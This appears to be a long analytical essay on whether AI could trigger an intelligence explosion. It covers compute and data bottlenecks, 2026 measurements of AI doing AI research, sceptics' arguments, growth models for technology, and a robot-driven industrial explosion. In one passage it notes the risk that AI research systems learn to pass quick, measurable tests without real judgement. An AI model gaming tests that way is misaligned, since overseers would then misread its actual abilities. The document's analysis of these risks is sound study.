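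The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two analyses of the data gave opposite answers, 2.58 and −0.10.

The first analysis uses computing power itself as the input. Its price fell sharply relative to wages over the decade, but companies bought so much of it that its share of their research costs rose. Companies behave this way when they can easily substitute computing power for labor.

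The second analysis assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. It therefore calculates how many experiments a company can run by dividing its research computing power by the computing power used to train its leading models. If training those models takes a hundred times more computing power, the same research computing power allows a hundredth as many full-scale experiments. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that more staff could not replace them. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would not improve the algorithms at all.

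In the second analysis, more efficient software does not solve the problem, because it lowers the cost of training experimental models and leading models by the same proportion. Learning more from small tests would help. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. But for some methods, success at small scale is weak evidence of success at large scale.

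Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year spent one-third as much on it as on training, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this assumption keeps the number of experiments constant, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first analysis has better data, but if it were the right one, accounting for the size of leading models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

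Even if thinking and computing power are complements, the ceiling on progress may be high. If the two start with equal weight in research, an unlimited supply of AI researchers multiplies the speed of progress by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.77 | About 10 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

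Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the thirtyfold ceiling for a value that economists might assume. That ceiling would still let a year of progress at today's pace happen in less than two weeks. A twofold ceiling would rule out a software intelligence explosion, because years of progress could not fit into months. The compute objection therefore depends on how high the ceiling is, which nobody has measured well.

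Ho and Whitfill propose measuring it more directly by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. A full test would require training runs as large as those of the leading companies, which few other organisations can afford.

### Data

Companies train language models on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that knows more than they do. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by letting a model try problems itself and learn from whether its attempts succeed.

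A system that learns only from itself tends to stop improving or get worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models criticise and revise their own answers. The gains usually level off after a few rounds, and without an outside signal of what is correct, revision often makes the answers worse. Training on text written by earlier models can also cause "model collapse", in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. The review finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

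In AI research, a system can test a new method by training a small model with it and measuring whether the model performs better. In biology, the evidence often comes from slower and more expensive experiments. A shortage of data may therefore produce an uneven explosion, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and not in others. The feedback loop itself would be at risk if AI systems that carry out research learned to pass quick, measurable tests but never learned to judge which research questions were worth asking.

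### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people do the other 10 per cent at their usual speed, the project finishes at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. For the project to finish thirty times faster, people could do only about 3 per cent of the work.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already run into this limit. Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical analysis on Interconnects, likewise predicts that AI will surpass people at coding tasks, but that the surrounding software will remain under largely the same constraints. A critic replied on Interconnects that the argument for an intelligence explosion concerns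 AI that beats people at the whole job of AI research, including the parts that are slow today.

Human bottlenecks may also shrink while the loop is running. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, in an economy whose growing output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years when software research is fully automated along with 5 per cent of the work in the other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough.

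The result depends mostly on that condition, and researchers have little data on which tasks will stay difficult. Six years is also longer than the months a software intelligence explosion would take, and the simulation relies on hardware research and economic growth as well as software. A few tasks that stay difficult would mainly limit the speed of AI progress. But if one of them were large and essential, such as choosing which experiments to run, it could prevent an explosion for as long as people had to do it.

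### Steps that take time

The time needed to train a leading model, now three months or more in some cases, limits how short Ord's generation time can be. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time either approach could save.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to show how testing time limits the value of intelligence. In the simulation, a researcher picks ideas from a list and tests them one at a time. A more intelligent researcher picks better ideas, but each test takes just as long. A researcher who always picks well can be at most ten times as fast as one who picks well a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When each test took a hundred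 times as long, the time needed to finish rose from about 9 units to about 900, even for the researcher who always picked well.

The tenfold limit follows from how the simulation defines intelligence. A cleverer researcher might also design shorter tests or run many at once, but the simulation leaves out both. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. Slow tests and training runs are therefore a reason to doubt an explosion within days, but a much weaker reason to doubt one within a year or two.

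### What companies and outsiders measured in 2026

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

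Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a March figure of 1 per cent, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it drew from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Claude is therefore rating its own contribution. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its internal data, which would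 let them check the ratings.

The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. The same limit applies to Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Progress might hardly speed up if the AI wrote code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, or if its code waited weeks for review.

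Benchmarks show what AI can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they cannot show how much it speeds up AI development. On one benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce published research results, success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. If that continued, by the middle of 2028 AI could complete projects that take a person several months. But METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on.

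When companies have no adequate tests left, they rely on opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while people set the priorities. But Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system that still needs people for such problems can save researchers a lot of work, but it cannot sustain the feedback loop without them.

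AI has also begun to do some of the work that requires judgment. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. In some situations, AI systems are also better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

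So far, this has not led to runaway AI progress. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. They trace each feedback loop and multiply the strengths of its links. For example, if 10 per cent better AI gives a company 5 per cent more effective research labour, and 10 per cent more of that labour makes AI 8 per cent better, the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An initial 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and the effect dies out. It would grow only if the loop's strength were above 1.

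A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops in current AI are too weak to sustain acceleration but are getting stronger, as one would expect while AI takes over a growing share of research. They also warn that AI might become better at AI research benchmarks without improving at the wider range of tasks that matter in the economy. In that case, a company could see impressive internal results even though its systems were good at only a narrow range of tasks.

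### The sceptics' case

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI can keep improving at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He argues that sustained acceleration is rare, so predictions of it need strong evidence, and that defenders of the hypothesis have offered little. Good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, and progress eventually reaches physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If each step up in intelligence requires many times more resources than the last, AI systems that are better at research might still improve their successors only slowly.

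The growth models already allow for ideas getting harder to find. The chess example also depends on the choice of scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But these replies do not answer Thorstad's main point. The models mostly measure efficiency, and nobody has shown how a doubling of efficiency translates into intelligence. His argument gives a reason to withhold belief in premise 2, but it does not show that the premise is false. Measurements like those of Cunningham and colleagues could provide evidence for or against it.

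In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), AI researcher François Chollet argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence, which always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A child who grows up without human contact does not develop ordinary human abilities, however good its brain. Most of what people can do depends on tools, language and knowledge accumulated by civilisation, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much more. Chollet adds that science already improves its own methods, yet it has needed exponentially more effort to sustain roughly linear progress.

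Chollet's objection works well against Good's picture of one machine redesigning its own mind. It is weaker against millions of AI researchers who share code, data and results inside a company and can improve their tools as well as themselves. They would have an environment, and part of it would speed up with them. The objection still holds in part, because processes in the outside world would run at their own pace, which limits how far the AI researchers could get without new experiments.

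El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives empirical reasons to doubt the feedback loop. He argues that nobody has ever observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that people devised every major advance in AI system design between 2023 and 2025. He also sees diminishing returns in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where yearly gains fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending grew almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as AI systems approached that limit. His first claim has held up better, since in August 2026 Anthropic still recorded no research work that AI did with full autonomy. However, the absence of an explosion before automation is complete is weak evidence about what would happen afterwards, because models of the feedback loop predict most of the acceleration for that stage.

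### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven were current or former scientists at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that carry out whole research projects. They agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen and how quickly. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

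The company scientists may know more about what their systems can do, or they may be too close to those systems to judge them well, and the interviews don't show which. The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations from earlier participants and personal contacts, including a training programme in AI safety.

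Participants heard an intelligence explosion defined as self-sustaining, "exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the growth model, growth is exponential when r is exactly 1 and progress does not accelerate. A researcher could therefore expect an explosion by this definition and still doubt that AI would ever compress years of progress into months.

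## Would superintelligence speed up all technology?

Unlike AI research, most sciences need laboratories, machines or patients, and often a lot of waiting. Premise 3, that superintelligence speeds up science and technology in general, therefore needs its own defence.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match humanity's research ability within two decades. They argue that the ten years after that would probably bring at least a century of technological progress at today's pace. To illustrate the speed, they imagine the century after 1925 passing ten times faster, with the first atomic bomb test in early 1927 and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

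### The calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the research effort of AI systems by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. AI reaches parity when it adds as much as a second copy of the world's research workforce of about ten million people would.

The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the AI rate 600 times faster, because 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compound growth better, it is about 80 times faster.

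Growth of about 25-fold a year in AI research effort hardly matters while AI does a tiny share of research. But if AI effort equals 1 per cent of human effort now, it will equal about a quarter in a year and about six times the human total in two years.

The trends might slow before or after parity, so the paper includes a cautious case in which training runs have already stopped growing and no software feedback loop starts:

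| Growth in the decade after parity | Cautious case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | About 10⁷-fold | About 10¹⁴-fold |

To turn research effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of growth equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI software:

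(1/A) · dA/dt = α · E^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology in the whole economy, E is total research effort and α is a constant. Economists' estimates for the United States suggest λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With effort growing 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.

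A century in a decade means improving ten times faster, or 12.5 per cent a year. Reaching that speed at once takes 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times as much effort. Keeping it up while ideas get harder to find takes effort growing at 40 per cent a year. Over ten years the total is

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about once a year, or grow roughly a thousandfold over the decade. In the cautious case, it grows ten million-fold. They calculate that this would make technology about 50 times as productive, equivalent to more than three hundred years of progress, even without an intelligence explosion.

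They then allow for laboratories and equipment. Staff account for about 70 per cent of research spending, so they split effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs, P:

E = C^0.7 · P^0.3

If physical inputs do not grow at all, the initial jump requires about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times, and thinking then has to grow by 57 per cent a year instead of 40. Together, these amount to about a 7,400-fold increase over the decade, which the paper rounds up to 10,000.

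These figures are approximate. An exact solution with smoothly growing effort raises the requirement to about 2,700-fold, or 80,000-fold with physical inputs fixed, and lowers the three hundred years to about 280. But 80,000 is still less than a hundredth of ten million, so the growth rates could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

The formula for combining thinking with physical inputs matters far more. Under this formula, enough thinking can produce any speed of progress, even with a fixed number of laboratories. Going 10 times faster takes 80 times as much thinking, and going 100 times faster takes about 6,400 times as much. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The conclusion therefore depends most on the premise that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of physical inputs.

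In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic formula, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which researchers first do the tasks that can run in parallel, until little remains except waiting for experiments that must happen one after another. Technological growth then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times more effort raises it from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. That is above the 15 per cent needed, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

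The result is weaker than they suggest, because technology would grow at 19.6 per cent a year only at the end of the decade. If effort rose fivefold each year, growth would average about 10.6 per cent, which would bring about 70 years of progress at today's pace in a decade. This estimate doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find.

### The weak-link argument

Amdahl's law limits laboratory science more than AI research, because more of its work happens outside a computer. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and AI speeds up 80 weeks of the work a hundredfold but cannot speed up the other 20. The project now takes 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 weeks, so it is only about 4.8 times faster.

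The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds money to the argument. A laboratory that saves on automated tasks can spend the savings on the rest, perhaps by hiring more technicians. If tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law and AI becomes infinitely good at its share of them, the speed-up per dollar is

1 / s²,

where s is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI does not improve. The share counts twice because the automated tasks no longer take up time and the money they used to cost now pays for more of the others.

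About two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to machines, buildings and materials. Jones first assumes that the machines, buildings and materials become infinitely productive. If AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, the tasks it does not improve account for half of today's spending, and research speeds up at most 4 times. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the human tasks, that share falls to one-fifteenth, and research speeds up at most 225 times.

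But intelligence does not make a particle accelerator or a cell culture infinitely productive. If AI leaves half of the non-human spending as it is, the maximum speed-up under the same formula falls from 225-fold to about 18-fold. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would then have to take over nearly four-fifths of what human researchers do, including manual work.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Both models allow a century of progress in a decade, but in Jones's model this depends on how many different tasks AI can do, and beyond a certain point, doing them better adds little. He points out that computers already take a minute to invert matrices that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

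His evidence for strong bottlenecks includes an earlier study, written with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, that covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, it found bottlenecks about as strong as in Amdahl's law. That estimate may not carry over to superintelligence, because the study compared teams of different people, and researchers who can rethink the whole project around what is scarce might get past bottlenecks that stop an ordinary team.

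### A drug and a proof

Drug development is the standard example of a slow field. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes ten years to develop: one to design the molecule, two for laboratory work in cells and animals, six for trials in people and one for approval. If AI designed the molecule in days and halved the laboratory work by choosing better experiments, the drug would still take about eight years, so development would be only 1.25 times faster. A trial that checks whether patients survive five years takes at least five years, however intelligent its designers are.

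Almost all the work of proving a theorem is thinking. An AI system can try an approach, find the gap and try another without waiting for anything outside the computer. Checking can be fast too, if the system writes the proof in a formal language that a program can verify line by line. Humans would still be slow to decide which theorems matter and to understand the proofs well enough to use them, but this need not hold mathematics back if other AI systems can build on the theorems directly.

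Most fields lie between these two. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, including computer science and computational biology, and slower progress in drug development and high-energy physics.

### Can better thinking replace slow experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to reduce the time spent waiting for results by replacing many physical experiments in fields such as materials science and the study of how drugs move through the body. They also expect AI researchers to learn more from existing data.

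The best example so far is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But they note that AlphaFold does not predict some of the details that experiments reveal, including ones essential to how drugs work. Jones uses AlphaFold to illustrate the problem of weak links, because radically improving one important task has not by itself done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

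Laboratories can also run more experiments at once, which can greatly increase the number of discoveries each year even though each experiment takes just as long. This helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and it requires more technicians, equipment and volunteers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people would move into experimental work at first, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and that robots would take over later.

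Fewer wasted trials would help even without more laboratories. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials works. If AI could predict failures well enough to raise that to one in two, the same hospitals and volunteers would produce five times as many useful drugs, although each drug would still take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when physical experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the most useful experiments.

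All three replies are strongest for total output over a decade and weakest for the time needed to get any one result. All three can help a society that wants fifty new medicines within ten years, but they mostly can't help one that needs a particular vaccine by next month.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, takes a position between instant transformation and mere improvement. He borrows the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from adding a little more of one input. For example, an air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot. He proposes treating intelligence as an input too, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

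His list of what can limit the return to intelligence starts with the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could predict only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and ethical limits also slow progress, and physical laws cannot be broken. Apart from physical laws, most of these limits loosen over time. For example, researchers might invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment.

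Amodei guesses that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He believes more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, because a small number of people make them, often repeatedly and on modest budgets. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

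The CRISPR example is good evidence that people overlook things, but weaker evidence that greater intelligence would have found them quickly. In hindsight we notice the one curiosity that became a tool and not the many that led nowhere. A smarter researcher in 1990 might still have needed to test a great many such curiosities.

Amodei is also more optimistic than most about trials. He attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit among side effects takes large, long studies. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he considers about a year realistic for drugs with strong effects. On the invented timetable above, that would cut an eight-year wait to little more than a year. It would not help with conditions that take decades to develop, such as ageing, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted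 the outcome.

He does not expect a century of biology in a single year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the delays he describes, unless a very large share of the work can run in parallel.

### Does slow progress in some fields hold back the rest?

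Against the weak-link argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that total progress is an average across fields. A century's worth could therefore arrive in a decade even if medicine made no progress, provided that mathematics, computing and other fast fields made enough.

Jones disagrees about how the average works. People need food, housing, health care and transport together, and a thousandfold improvement in software does not make up for a shortage of homes. When one sector becomes much more productive, its products usually get cheaper and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so the slow sectors come to dominate the total. Farming in the United States once employed a large part of the workforce and now produces less than 1 per cent of national income. Jones describes a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy.

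The objection seriously weakens the calculation, because A stands for productivity in the whole economy. It weakens the broader claim about discoveries and inventions much less, and the worry about concentrated power even less. Breaking into computers doesn't require progress in every part of the economy, and a country could gain a military advantage from advances in two or three fields while its hospitals stayed the same.

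### From discovery to use

An invention changes little until people use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (decisions to use them) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use spreads). Diffusion may require companies to reorganise and legislators to change the law, and it is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades.

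In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan supports this view by noting that about 40 per cent of adults in the United States were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures describe much weaker systems than today's, so they are better evidence of how people adopt new tools than of what the tools can now do. He also argues that slow adoption holds back innovation, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

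*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises forecasters who write as if AI would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The criticism applies to any forecast that moves straight from a discovery to its use throughout society, for example from designing a cure to curing patients.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis and extends it to AI that improves itself. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments and companies have many chances to shape what happens and less need to worry about the speed of development.

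This is a strong argument about society as a whole, but a single organisation can deploy a technology without waiting for others to adopt it. A hospital system needs regulators, insurers and thousands of doctors to accept a new treatment. An intelligence agency with a new tool for breaking into computers needs only its own staff, and its targets do not have to adopt anything. The same is true of an AI company that uses its own research systems internally. Slow diffusion therefore delays the benefits of a technology more reliably than it delays a determined group from using it.

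*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### Why uneven acceleration is dangerous

If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology speeding up on its own has the same effect as everything else slowing down. If technology moved ten times faster, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, leaving leaders far less time to think.

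Faster research can also change the order in which inventions arrive. Suppose that at today's pace a defence is 15 years away and the weapon it protects against is 20 years away. Now suppose that work on the weapon goes ten times faster because designing it mostly takes computation, while work on the defence goes only twice as fast because it needs safety trials and new equipment. The weapon then arrives after 2 years and the defence after 7.5, which leaves five and a half years without protection. Speeding up research on both has made the world less safe, even though nobody favoured the weapon.

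Uneven progress could also leave some defences behind attacks, because those defences depend on slow steps even when AI does all the thinking instantly. AI that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it, and a program that checks proofs can show that some code is free of certain errors. But a repair protects only the computers whose owners install it, and an attacker needs just one computer that has not been repaired. Similarly, a vaccine has to be safe for millions of healthy people, and someone has to make and deliver the doses.

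Institutions also have fixed delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Before authorising it, the US drug regulator held a meeting, which took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. The regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. There are good reasons to keep the notice period, since it gives outsiders time to prepare and object. But if technology advanced ten times faster than it does today, a month's wait would cover nearly a year of technological change at today's pace.

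The caution that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in safety-critical areas can make this worse. Hospitals, electricity companies and regulators have good reasons to test a new AI system for a long time before they rely on it, but someone who wants to attack them can use it on the day it becomes available.

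## How fast machines could expand physical production

Premise 4, that new technology turns into physical and military capability, depends on how fast production can grow. A design for a better drone or battery is of little use until a factory builds it, and a factory needs workers, equipment, materials and electricity. Software is an exception, because a program for breaking into computers can be used as soon as it is written, and copying it costs almost nothing.

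Human labour is the bottleneck in physical production today, and robots directed by AI could remove it. The mines, power stations and factories would together have to make all their own parts, but no single robot would have to build another. Output could then grow as fast as the whole system can copy itself.

### From AI-directed workers to very small machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, for much the same reasons the chip production loop lags behind the software loop. Even with a perfected design, making millions of robots would take years.

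In the opening stage, people still do the manual work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, so that AI could advise each of them in real time and reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from three components:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
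| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to manual work |

Multiplying the two gains gives 12, which they round to about 10. I think this is too high. The best firms are the best partly because they already employ the best workers, so multiplying them counts some of that advantage twice. Producing ten times as much also requires far more steel and electricity, and good advice to workers does not supply those.

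Autonomous factories come next, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the stock of robots and other machinery would initially take to double. One estimate starts from existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of their buildings and equipment, so reinvesting all of that value could double the stock in about two years. Labour costs make this too optimistic, but running factories day and night would roughly offset them, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

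The other estimate begins with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the price assumes the factory already exists, and building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human designers and managers lowers it to about one year. The note's appendix concludes with a more cautious initial doubling time of "a few years".

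Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots follow the same pattern and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each.

The last stage, nanotechnology, is the most speculative. Small things are faster to build than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to shrink until they can assemble almost any structure, perhaps atom by atom. Nobody has built such a machine, so they use animals to estimate its maximum growth rate. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that machines might eventually do the same. The comparison is optimistic because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an industrial system has to start from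 ore and sunlight.

### Computing how fast an economy can copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, instead uses national accounts to ask how fast the economy could grow if labour were no longer scarce. Binder starts from an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other.

A toy economy with two industries shows how the method works. Suppose there are 100 machines. In a year, each machine can either make 4 tonnes of steel or turn 4 tonnes of steel into one new machine. If 50 machines make steel, they produce 200 tonnes, exactly enough for the other 50 to build 50 new machines. The economy grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. No other split can sustain faster growth, because either steel piles up or the machine builders run short of it.

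If every machine needed an operator and there were only 100 operators, the 50 new machines would be useless. Without that limit, growth depends only on what it takes to build a machine. Building one new machine per year takes two existing machines, one to make the steel and one to turn it into a machine, so the stock grows by 50 per cent a year. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall to 40 per cent.

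For hundreds of industries, the same calculation is

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x.

Here x lists every industry's output. The table A gives the goods that industries use up for each unit they produce, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment they need in place. All remaining output goes into new equipment. John von Neumann showed how to find g, the fastest growth rate that all the industries can sustain together, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

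Binder applied this to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. He first made labour free and then added other costs and delays. With plants running around the clock except for realistic maintenance, he found:

| Added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
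| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The calculation assumes full automation of production and no other new technology. It also assumes robot bodies at $30,000 each and AI that needs about as much computing power as a human brain, a quantity uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still a doubling time of 1.5 years. With free labour and current working hours, the economies of most other rich countries that Binder examined would double in one to two years.

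A reader of the series suggested that chip production might limit growth. In his replies to comments, Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but he concedes that the bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. He also accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power, though he expects costs to fall quickly.

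The table describes an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. To reach that mix, today's economy would have to raise construction from about 5 to 20 per cent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent.

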